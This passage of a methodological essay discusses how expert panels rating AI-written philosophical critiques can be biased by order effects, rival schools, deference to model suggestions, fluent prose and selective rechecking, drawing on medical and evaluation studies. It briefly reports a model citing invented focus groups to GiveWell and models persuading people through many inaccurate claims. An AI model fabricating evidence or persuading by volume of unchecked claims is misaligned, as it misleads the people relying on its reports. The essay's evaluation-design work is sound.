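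In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

Order effects can produce both false agreement and false disagreement. If all panel members see the critiques in the same order, the order will tend to shift their ratings in the same direction, creating a shared error even if they never confer. If each member sees a different order, some of their disagreement will come from the order rather than from their views.

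Regina Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* (2015), defends philosophers by pointing out that they already knew these cases and principles and most other participants did not. The two groups were doing different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show whether philosophical training helps with unfamiliar cases. Others argue that philosophers' expertise lies in constructing and criticising arguments, not in having better intuitions. Costa used that skill in her objection to the story of the dying sister, when she noticed that the man would be at fault even without the promise.

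Rini's point weakens the comparison between groups, but the order still changed the philosophers' own answers. The appeal to argument is more promising for critiques, since rating them mostly means checking what follows from what. But many critiques rely on thought experiments, and the studies give little reason to expect philosophers' reactions to those to be unusually stable.

### When the model agrees with the experts

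When a model that learned from the experts' books and papers agrees with a panel, it may be more like a guru's follower than an outsider whose agreement adds support. Philosophers have been publishing objections to the main positions in ethics for centuries, and if a model reproduces a standard objection, experts who learned the same one are likely to approve. Their approval shows that the model can find and apply an objection that experts respect, which is useful, but the model's own endorsement gives little further reason to think the objection is sound.

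The Qwen model trained on LMCA has a similar limitation. It might correct some of Cooper's careless mistakes, but it has probably learned to repeat any errors that come from her standing assumptions.

GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donations to them, ran into this problem when it asked models to criticise its own work. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes GiveWell's trial between May and September 2025 in six areas, including bed nets, water chlorination and treatment for syphilis. GiveWell first had a model summarise the academic literature. It then gave a model that summary and GiveWell's reports, and asked it to come up with 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the reports already covered them, and choose the best 15. GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently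 useful.

The researchers judged about 85 per cent of the critiques either unlikely to affect their conclusions or based on misunderstandings. GiveWell's lists for the six areas add up to 17 issues worth investigating, of which only six were new to the researchers. They had already identified the other 11 but had left them out of the material they gave the model. For example, the model suggested that families who receive preventive malaria drugs might become less careful about using bed nets. GiveWell took such matches as some evidence that models can find real problems in its work.

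A reader of GiveWell's forum post about the trial objected that a concern left out of the supplied material might still have been in the model's training data. For example, the model might have been repeating a GiveWell employee's blog comment about the best dose of chlorine. GiveWell replied that the matching concerns did not appear in its public writing on those topics either.

That is a good answer to the charge that the model copied GiveWell, but both could have got their concerns from the same public health literature. For instance, the World Health Organization's guidelines on drinking water discuss the harmful by-products of chlorination, a concern that both raised. If both drew on the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be. The results also suggest that the models relied heavily on published work, since they pointed GiveWell to unfamiliar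 studies about syphilis but added little on bed nets, where its researchers already knew the literature well.

One of the matches shows that a model can produce the same critique as experts without good evidence for it. The model's critique was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less keen to invest in piped water, and GiveWell's researchers had already planned to look into this. But the model cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi, and when the researchers asked about these, it could not substantiate them. GiveWell concluded that the evidence was probably invented. The concern was still plausible because the researchers had their own reasons for it, but the model would have received full credit under a score based on matches.

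The new concerns may be more informative about what models can contribute. One was that comparing children's weight before and after treatment for severe malnutrition would make the programme look better than it is, because children enter treatment when their weight is unusually low and some would gain weight anyway. GiveWell's researchers had not considered this, and agreed that it probably inflated their estimates. Readers can check this reasoning without counting how many people or models endorse it.

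GiveWell's questions are mostly empirical, so better data could eventually show which concerns matter. There is no similar later test for a match on a conceptual question. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30 per cent of critiques were relevant. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how many of the relevant ones came from the models' own analysis.

### Critiques that are sound only for one school

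Experts sometimes disagree systematically because they belong to schools with different premises. Suppose someone argues for taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because people who do so nearly always become rich. The critique is that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way the player gets $1,000 more by taking both.

Causal decision theorists, who evaluate a choice by what it brings about, will regard this critique as close to a refutation and might give it 0.9. Evidential decision theorists, who evaluate a choice by how good the outcome is likely to be given that someone makes it, might give it 0.1 because they think it assumes that only the effects of the choice matter, which is the point in dispute. A panel drawn from either school would agree closely, but the two panels would reach opposite verdicts. A mixed panel's average would depend mainly on how many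 people the organisers had invited from each school.

Two ratings of the critique, one for each set of premises, would be clearer. An evidential theorist can accept that the critique succeeds if only effects matter, without accepting that premise. If members of both schools agree on that conditional claim, their agreement is better evidence than agreement among the same number of experts from one school, because they don't share the disputed premise.

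The schools can also agree that a critique fails. Suppose another critique claims that the closed box will probably contain the million even if the player takes both boxes, because the predictor is nearly always right. Both schools should reject this critique, because a reliable predictor will usually have left the box empty for such a player.

Conditional ratings don't settle which school is right. If there is a fact about whether only effects matter, one school is wrong about the first critique, and the critique is sound or unsound regardless of how the ratings are reported. Conditional ratings also don't excuse ordinary mistakes. Adeyemi could not defend her 0.8 for the dying sister's story by saying that it is sound according to her school, because her mistake, if Costa is right, was to overlook another explanation of the man's guilt.

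Outside philosophy, experts' training can lead them to differ without any of them being wrong. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* mentions a study in which maintenance workers, landscapers and taxonomists broadly agreed on how to classify local trees, but only the landscapers tended to group them by usefulness. If raters differ like this about what a critique is for, the organisers can ask them to rate it separately for each purpose. They can't do the same with Newcomb's problem, because the two schools are answering the same question and the player has to choose.

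## Do expert raters defer to the model or to one another?

Raters can come to agree with a model, or with one another, without judging the critique for themselves. They may have seen the model's rating before giving their own, or fluent, confident writing may have persuaded them. They may guess that a model wrote the critique and mark it up or down for that reason, or they may give way to a colleague in discussion. Deference means changing a rating because of who holds a view or how confidently they state it, rather than the reasons they give for it. Most experiments on deference among experts come from medicine, where researchers can check advice against a known right answer, so their results apply to critiques of arguments only by analogy.

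### Seeing the model's rating first

Suppose Adeyemi, Brandt and Costa had learned that a model rated the critique about the dying sister 0.75, and each had then chosen a rating halfway between 0.75 and the one they would have given alone.

| Rater | Rating alone | Rating after seeing the model's 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Brandt | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Costa | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.59 |

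The gap between the highest and lowest ratings has halved, from 0.70 to 0.35, and so has each philosopher's distance from the model. The panel looks more consistent and the model looks more accurate, though none of the philosophers has thought of a new reason. If Costa was right about the story, the average rating has also moved further from the correct one.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the 560 later estimates, a person's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so on average people moved a little less than halfway towards the AI. The AI's weight was higher when participants had only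 ten seconds per image, and more experienced people relied on it less. Estimates made with the AI were more accurate on average. But in 38 cases, or 7 per cent, someone who had been on the right side of a clinical threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, while in 29 cases the AI corrected a mistake.

This task is more like rating critiques than most medical tasks are, because the answer is a number on a continuous scale. But the weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. Nobody estimated the same images twice without help, and a second unaided estimate would often have been closer to the AI's too, because both track the true percentage.

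Randomised trials avoid that problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the three affected cases was presumably larger, since the other three recommendations were unaltered. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model.

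Experience only partly protects raters from deferring to a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the later ones. Explanations don't necessarily help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations.

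Diagnosing autism is a more subjective task. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis, and 40.0 per cent when it didn't. Some of that difference may be because the cases the software gets wrong are also harder for people.

Other studies found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But only 120 of the 5,264 predictions they saw were wrong, so this happened in about a tenth of the cases where it could have. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary clinics, where researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who received model-written assessments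 from those of other doctors. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they did when an assessment was wrong.

The clearest experiment on subjective judgements about text tested only lay raters. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Crowdworkers who worked alone chose 40 per cent of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, while those who saw the suggestions chose between 81 and 87 per cent. One label, for people who based their decisions on data, was given to 4 excerpts without the suggestions and 19 with them.

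Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missing and extra labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. The researchers suggest that specialists might be better at resisting the model's influence, which is plausible, but the medical results make it unlikely that they would resist it completely.

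### Fluent prose and apparent support

A rater who never sees a model's verdict still has to read the critique, which a model may have written very persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, among other people. The people being persuaded were lay participants in online surveys, so the study doesn't show that models can persuade experts.

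Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human debater or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

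The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could also barely detect falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

An LMCA rater is in a better position than these participants. She can reread the text, and under the rubric she should judge how much of it is correct and give no credit for additional claims that fail. Knowledge also seems to help a little, since the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But if a critique makes ten claims, she still has to check all ten, and she may tire before the end. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who returned for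 a follow-up, typically ten months later. A rater may therefore rate a forceful critique differently immediately after reading it than she would later.

There is little direct evidence on how fluent writing affects experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that assured language makes clinicians trust a model too much, but found no study that tested this directly. The closest experiment concerns citations, which can make an answer look well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, looked at a model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

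The harm appeared where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought at least one source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Wrong answers that come with relevant-looking sources may be more plausible to begin with, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources generously. Still, the physicians who changed a correct answer did so after checking the evidence and finding it adequate, not simply because the model disagreed.

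*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a July 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, suggests how something similar might happen with arguments. It quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sees "a huge cognitive difference between nodding along while reading something" and producing a text. He is warning people who let a model write for them and then check that the result says what they think. Once words are on the page, he says, it is easy to accept wording that only approximates what you think.

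Raters can also agree without checking the argument. A reader of the dying sister's story only has to follow it and feel that the man did wrong. To see the flaw, Costa had to imagine a version without the promise, which was not on the page. Fluent text gives readers fewer occasions to stop and do that. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result, and it applies equally to a fluent human critic.

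Appearances can influence an expert's marks. In the comments on the post, Matthew Braham described having Claude help grade 49 answers to a question in his ethics exam. When he compared the results, he found that he had missed things, and that he had been lenient with elegant handwriting and harsh with scrawls. This is one person's informal account, but handwriting has even less to do with the quality of an argument than fluency does.

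### Guessing that a model wrote it

Schwitzgebel mainly argues that readers should care who wrote a philosophical text, because an expert's authorship is evidence that the text deserves attention, even if a model could have produced the same words. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but readers have limited time and can't check everything. Some commenters replied that publication in a leading journal would already show that a paper was worth reading, whoever or whatever wrote it.

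Raters need this evidence less than ordinary readers do because they have already agreed to read the critique. But authorship can also affect how hard they try to understand it. One commenter on the post noticed that when a passage by Claude was hard to follow, he had no confidence that it made sense, whereas he had always assumed that a difficult human passage would be worth the effort. Another commenter reported the same experience.

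Raters may score the same critique differently depending on who they think wrote it. Suppose a critique says only that the position "confuses the wrong with the harm". A rater who thinks a philosopher wrote it may work out that breaking a promise could wrong a dead person without harming them, which would be a serious objection. A rater who thinks a model wrote it may dismiss the phrase as empty and give the critique 0.1.

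The guess could also raise a rating, if the rater thinks models are knowledgeable and impartial. The available experiments don't show a large effect in either direction. Schroeder and colleagues told some of their lay raters that the suggested labels came from AI, and this made no notable difference to how helpful the raters found the labels. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) studied experts' attitudes and found that physicians were sceptical of models' conclusions when they couldn't see the evidence behind them, but it didn't vary whether the conclusions were labelled as AI-generated. None of this research shows how philosophers would rate a critique with and without an AI label.

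LMCA's raters don't see where a critique came from, although a few early ratings predate that rule. Cooper and colleagues admit it is often obvious when a model wrote one. Most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak, so a rater who has read hundreds of them will reasonably expect the next one to be weak too. That expectation will usually be correct, but it could lower the rating of the occasional good critique. Other raters who have read the same critiques will share the expectation, so they may agree about a critique that none of them has read generously.

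### Rechecking only the disagreements

Cooper and colleagues used their best model judges both to choose critiques and to improve the ratings. Cooper looked again at the critiques on which her rating differed most from those of the strongest models. This finds careless mistakes efficiently, but it can make the models look better than they are, even if every change she made was correct.

Suppose a rater and a model each judge whether 100 critiques are sound. The rater judges 80 correctly and the model 70.

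| Who is right | Critiques | Do they agree at first? | What happens if the rater rechecks disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Yes | Nothing |
| Only the rater | 20 | No | She looks again and keeps her verdict |
| Only the model | 10 | No | She corrects her mistake |
| Neither | 10 | Yes | Nothing |

At first, the model agrees with the rater on 70 critiques, which happens to match its true accuracy. The rater then rechecks the 30 disagreements and gets every one right. This improves her ratings, and she is now right about 90 critiques. But the model now agrees with her on 80, although it is still right about only 70. She still makes ten mistakes, all shared with the model, because nothing prompted her to recheck the critiques on which they agreed.

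If she had rechecked 30 critiques at random, she would have corrected about six mistakes. The model had made about half of the same mistakes, so the corrections would lower its agreement with her about as much as they raised it, and its score would stay at about 70. Rechecking all 100 would also leave it at 70.

One-sided rechecking also gives the model an advantage over other models. A second model could also be right about 70 critiques but make mistakes unrelated to the first model's or the rater's. Its expected agreement with the rater would rise only from 62 to 66, while the first model's rises from 70 to 80.

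Claude Opus 4 mistakenly gave 0.9 to the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. If Cooper had carelessly given it 0.9 too, comparing the two ratings would not have flagged the mistake. Using several strong judges reduces this risk, except for mistakes they all make.

It is unclear how much this has affected LMCA, because the researchers don't report how many ratings Cooper changed this way. They used her first ratings when they compared GPT-5 with her colleagues on the shared critiques, so rechecking can't have influenced that comparison. The dataset includes those first ratings, so anyone with access could score the models against both the original and the revised ones.

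In the test with 52 critiques, Cooper rechecked nearly all her ratings, which removes most of the selection problem. She felt that seeing the best models' judgements added little to the rechecking, but that is her impression of how useful they were, and people may not notice when seeing a number shifts their own rating slightly towards it.

GPT-5's distance from Cooper's first ratings was 0.206, and its distance from the group's final average was 0.169. The smaller distance could reflect a drift towards the model, but it would also be expected if rechecking, discussion and averaging had removed mistakes. A better test would be whether Cooper's revisions brought her ratings closer to those of models whose judgements she could see than to those of equally good models whose judgements she couldn't.

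### Giving way in discussion

Raters can also defer to one another. LMCA rightly tells raters to revise a rating only for reasons, but a rater who gives way to a confident colleague may sincerely believe that the colleague's reasons persuaded them.

Suppose Costa tells Adeyemi that the man would be at fault even if he had never made the promise, and Adeyemi lowers her rating from 0.8 to 0.2. If the reason persuaded her, she should be able to explain it in her own words and should mark down other critiques with the same gap, including ones Costa has never seen. She would also have lowered her rating if she had read the point in an unsigned note. If she was deferring, Costa might have changed her rating just by saying the critique was obviously weak. She would keep rating similar critiques highly, and might return to about 0.8 if she rated this one again alone some months later.

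Across many critiques, good reasons should move whoever had overlooked something, while deference should mostly move people towards senior or self-assured colleagues. LMCA could count how often the other raters moved towards Cooper and how often she moved towards them. Raters who revise after a discussion can also record the cause in a comment. A lopsided count would not prove deference, though, because Cooper had already rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings and so probably had fewer slips left to correct.

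The disagreements that remained are evidence against wholesale conformity. On the critique about the person born without legs, neither Cooper yielded to the majority nor her three colleagues to the project's main rater. Smaller concessions would be harder to detect, especially in the middle of the strength scale, where raters who have run out of arguments may be tempted to agree on a rating between their own.

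Being persuaded by reasons doesn't always improve a rater's judgment, either. The dermatologists who abandoned correct answers had looked at the sources and thought they supported the model's answer. Even raters who follow LMCA's instruction perfectly can all accept the same bad argument from an articulate colleague.

### When deference is reasonable

Ignoring a model with a good record can be foolish. Averaging the estimates of two equally accurate judges whose errors are independent reduces the typical error by about 30 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a rational person would generally move about halfway towards good independent advice, and that people usually move only about 30 per cent of the way. By that standard, the pathologists' weight of 0.44 wasn't excessive in general, though their AI made substantial errors on about half of the images.

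Deferring to a model can improve experts' judgments. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, seeing the model's answer led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. *AI Consilium* describes trials in which physicians with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone, which suggests some of them might have done better by deferring more. Braham asked why anyone should prefer human error to a machine's accuracy, although he didn't want fully automatic grading. A philosopher deciding whether to revise a paper could reasonably give a good model's verdict some weight, just as she would a respected colleague's.

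But a rater who defers to a model can no longer test it. If she gives the model's rating half the weight, she halves the gap between their ratings, and if she gives it all the weight, they agree perfectly however bad the model is. The medical researchers could tell when deference helped because they knew the right diagnoses. A model's record on conceptual questions consists largely of past agreement with experts, and if those experts saw its ratings before giving their own, some of that agreement only reflects the model's own ratings.

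A good record in medicine or mathematics could justify some trust in a model's views on promises, but success in one field is weak evidence about another. Deference would also hide a later decline. Suppose a new version of a trusted model starts to overrate critiques that tell moving stories. If raters judge alone, they will disagree with the model more often than before, and its score will fall. But if they have learned to trust it, they will raise their own ratings of those critiques, and the score may hardly change.

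## How should a panel of expert raters be designed?

Once a rater has seen a model's score or heard a colleague's opinion, nobody can find out what she would have said without it. The panel's organisers therefore have to make most design decisions before anyone reads a critique.

### Who should rate?

Kim and colleagues matched each paper to scientists from its own subfield, and the scientists' comments show why this helps. The weakness they mentioned most often in model-written reviews was ignorance of a field's norms, which came up in 54 of 260 comments. For example, a GPT-5.2 review criticized a particle physics paper for giving outsiders too little detail to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internally and that authors aren't expected to release it. A scientist from another field might easily have accepted the criticism.

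However, the expert was reporting a convention, and conventions can be bad. A moral philosopher might likewise dismiss a critique because her field stopped discussing it years ago, even if nobody ever answered it. Adding one or two raters from a neighbouring field is an easy precaution, though they will make more technical mistakes. The main drawback of matching is that specialists are scarce. Kim and colleagues needed 45 scientists for 82 papers. Raters should also be able to hand back a critique they aren't qualified to judge. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of correct and flawed solutions with expert notes on the errors, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reassigned science questions when an expert admitted to lacking the background.

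If a topic has rival schools, the panel needs similar numbers from each, even if one school is much larger in the profession, because the aim is to compare the schools, not to poll the profession. People don't always reason as their label suggests, so the organisers need to do more than ask raters which school they belong to. In decision theory, they could use the 130 questions in DTBench about attitudes to problems like Newcomb's. According to Dhoot and colleagues, each answer is tagged with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither, so a rater's answers show how often she sides with each. Few other topics have such a questionnaire. Where there isn't one, the organisers can ask raters about the disputed premises before they see any critiques, since a good critique might change their answers.

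A position's author knows what they meant, but also has a reason to find critiques of it weak. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Liang and others in which more than 300 researchers rated a model's feedback on their own manuscripts. Such ratings are a sensible way to learn whether authors find feedback useful, but not whether it is sound. On a panel, the author could answer questions about the text's meaning without scoring anything. The organisers should add these answers to the position before the critics start writing, because otherwise a critic may lose marks for missing a qualification that wasn't in the text.

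People who wrote critiques for the study should not rate them. LMCA's researchers wrote some of its critiques, which is hard to avoid in a small team but easy to avoid when recruiting a new panel.

### What should they score?

Kim and colleagues split each review into individual criticisms, because two reviews can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Human reviews contained from 1 to 72 criticisms, and readers would learn little about any one of them from a single score for the longest review.

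But splitting a conceptual critique can destroy it. In the earlier position, Z follows from either X or Y. If the organisers split a critique that refutes both X and Y, each half removes only a third of the position's support, and no rater sees the full refutation. The organisers should therefore separate points that stand alone and keep together points that work only in combination. Whoever decides which points to separate should not know who wrote the critique.

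Asking raters for several scores helps locate a disagreement but takes longer. Kim and colleagues saved time by asking about a critique's significance only if the scientist had judged it correct. Cooper and colleagues have considered a similar shortcut for LMCA, since many imprecise critiques are clearly bad and measuring exactly how bad may waste an expert's time. A new panel could let raters mark a critique as clearly unsatisfactory and move on. For the rest, an overall score and a sentence naming the claim the critique attacks would probably be enough. Writing that sentence takes less time than filling in LMCA's other six scales and makes it much easier to see whether two raters have read the critique the same way.

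### What should they see?

Hiding the critics' names is easy, but other information can reveal who they are. Cooper and colleagues later had to hide some of the tags they used to organise LMCA, because these could also have influenced raters. In Kim and colleagues' study, the fixed format of the model-written critiques was a clue to their source. The scientists also had to say which AI reviewers matched the best human reviewer of each paper, so by then they must have known which reviews were written by AI and which by humans.

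Rewriting all critiques in one style would remove many of these clues. Recchia and colleagues did something similar for difficult science questions. GPT-4 drafted both the correct and the flawed solutions as numbered steps, and experts checked them, revising or rewriting 45 of the 191 correct solutions. A model's rewrites therefore need careful checking even when the right answer is known, though a current model would probably need fewer corrections than GPT-4.

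The rewriter may also improve the critiques. If the rewriter expands the bare phrase "confuses the wrong with the harm" into a clear argument about wronging the dead, the panel will be rating the rewriter's argument. A second person should compare each new version with the original and reject additions. Even a faithful rewrite removes differences in clarity, so the organisers can't use the ratings to judge which critic writes better.

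After rating, each panel member can guess which critiques came from a model. With 20 model-written and 20 human-written critiques, a rater guessing at random will get about 20 right, and will get 27 or more right only about once in 50 attempts. A rater who does that well has probably recognised the style. The organisers can then check whether she gave lower scores to the critiques she thought were model-written, including any that were actually written by humans.

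### When should they talk?

Raters should score alone first and discuss their scores later, because earlier discussion would make it impossible to tell agreement from deference. LMCA works this way and keeps both sets of ratings. Philosophers could also write down the weakest point of a position before reading any critiques, just as programmers in one part of *FindTheFlaws* judged whether a program worked before reading arguments for and against it. Writing it down takes a few minutes and gives the philosophers something to compare with a critique that might otherwise persuade them by its fluency, but they may then favour critiques that resemble their own.

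Each rater should receive the positions in a different random order. In LMCA's rating test, the positions came in a fixed order and two raters didn't reach the end, so the later positions had fewer ratings. LMCA also shows critiques of the same position one after another, which saves rereading, but a middling critique may look better after a terrible one. Shuffling the critiques within each position spreads this effect across them.

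Before a meeting, the organisers can circulate the raters' written reasons without names or scores. A rater who changes her mind at that stage has responded to the reasons, or at least not to who wrote them. Each rater gives a second rating after reading the reasons and a third after the meeting. The organisers can publish these with the initial ratings, so readers can see how much the ratings changed only after the raters met.

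### Testing the panel itself

Nobody can check a panel's verdicts on contested critiques against the truth, but organisers can include some critiques whose merit is known. For example, the position about promises to the dead assumes that promises bind *only because* breaking them harms the recipient. If the organisers change "only because" to "whenever", the conclusion no longer follows, since a promise might also bind for some other reason. The critique "The position doesn't rule out other reasons for keeping a promise" is sound against the altered version but misreads the original, which explicitly rules them out.

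Half the panel rates the critique against one version of the position, and half rates it against the other. Because the critique is word for word the same, raters can't use its style to tell when it is sound. It should score much higher with the version it is sound against, though perhaps not 1. Under LMCA's rubric, a critique loses some strength if a small and obvious change to the position would avoid it, and restoring the original wording would be such a change.

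*FindTheFlaws* contains planted errors of both kinds in fields with answer keys. For the science questions, the researchers asked experts to make the flaws subtle enough to fool people with limited training, and the experts changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts. For programming, the researchers had GPT-4 argue that working programs contained bugs, sometimes by asking it to imagine a manipulative programmer.

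A panel should also rate critiques that are right that a position fails but wrong about why, like the bad critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. Such critiques are common. The programmers found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that had reached the correct verdict on a program. Asking raters to name the flaw is a harder test than asking for a score. In one programming task, experts could tell 92 per cent of the time whether an argument was right about a program, but their descriptions of the flaw in a bad argument matched the reference only 60 per cent of the time, and only 26 per cent when the argument had the right verdict and the wrong reasons. A Claude model decided which descriptions matched, and Recchia and colleagues think some of the items were ambiguous, so these figures may understate what the experts noticed.

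Planted errors can be artificial, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. Real reviews contain more natural examples of alleged flaws that don't exist. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study noted 37 comments in which a model complained that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in detail. Critics of philosophical positions presumably make the same mistake, for example by objecting that an author ignores a reply that appears two paragraphs later. Anyone can verify this kind of error by reading the text.

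Experts outside the panel should check the planted items first, since even official answers can be disputed. On 97 of the 319 medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, neither of two clinicians reached the official answer, and the researchers marked those questions as unreliable. Another part of the collection tests grammar in Lojban, an artificial language with formal rules. A reviewer challenged 18 of the 48 questions because he thought neither answer was grammatical. Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the rules in question makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the answer key reflected one school's view. An answer key for ethics can certainly have the same problem.

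Raters should probably know that some items are planted, but not how many, because a rater who hears that a third of the critiques are planted may start looking for those instead of judging the arguments. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model whose answers they were reviewing had got only 20 per cent of the questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69 to 58 per cent, while the others' hardly changed. This is weak evidence that such information affects ratings, since the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones.

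To measure consistency, the organisers can show raters some of the same critiques again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones. They need enough of these repeats and enough planted items. A rater who judges 18 of 20 planted items correctly could easily have a true success rate anywhere between 70 and 97 per cent, so 20 items are enough to identify a careless rater but too few to rank good ones.

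### Questions that look conceptual but have answers

DTBench is useful for testing raters because its questions resemble contested ones. According to Epoch AI, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of them, and a second expert checked every answer. The 407 scored questions concern what follows when one agent's choice is evidence about another's, such as in a game between copies of the same program.

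An invented question of this kind is how accurate the predictor in Newcomb's problem must be before evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth more when p is above 0.5005. Causal decision theorists will give the same answer, although they think the recommendation is wrong.

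Random guessing scores 40 per cent on DTBench, so a raw score overstates how many answers a rater knows. If she knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, the share she knows is (score − 0.4) / 0.6. A score of 70 per cent means she knows about half.

A low score is a good reason to leave someone off a panel on decision theory. A high score shows that a rater can work out what each theory recommends, but not that she can tell which theory is right or how much weight to give an intuition. These abilities can differ widely in models. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the scored questions correctly, but Cooper and colleagues reported that the best LMCA scores were still well below their estimated ceiling.

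Testing raters with planted flaws has the same limitation. Passing shows that raters read carefully and can follow an argument, which judging contested critiques also requires. But all the raters might pass and still accept the critique about choosing a deaf embryo because they share its premise.

### Reporting disagreement

Suppose eight decision theorists, four from each school, rate three critiques of arguments about Newcomb's problem:

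| Critique | Causal theorists | Evidential theorists | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 |

Critiques A, B and C all have an average rating of 0.5, but the panel considers only B middling. The two schools disagree about A, giving it average ratings of 0.9 and 0.1. The panel is just as sharply divided over C, but the disagreement is within each school, so both schools average 0.5. Reporting the spread of ratings would distinguish A and C from B, and reporting the average for each school would distinguish A from C.

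The raters' notes on what each text claims may explain their disagreement over C. Perhaps half of them read the position as advice to someone standing in front of the boxes, and the other half as advice about what sort of person to be before the predictor makes its prediction. A critique could refute the first reading without refuting the second. The organisers can ask everyone to rate C twice, once for each reading. If the ratings then converge, the raters disagreed only about how to read the position. Any remaining disagreement is about substance, and the organisers should report it separately. With A, the raters would presumably agree about what the critique claims and still give opposite scores.

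Publishing every rating lets readers make these comparisons themselves. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, compares GPT-5's scores for papers with those of human evaluators in *LLM vs. Human Ratings*. The evaluators also gave a range for each score. The Unjournal's summary data average the evaluators' scores and the ends of their ranges, so ranges of 20 to 30 and 70 to 80 would become 45 to 55, which overlaps neither and looks fairly precise. Its chart is more informative because it plots each evaluator's score and draws a band covering all their ranges, which in this example would run from 20 to 80.

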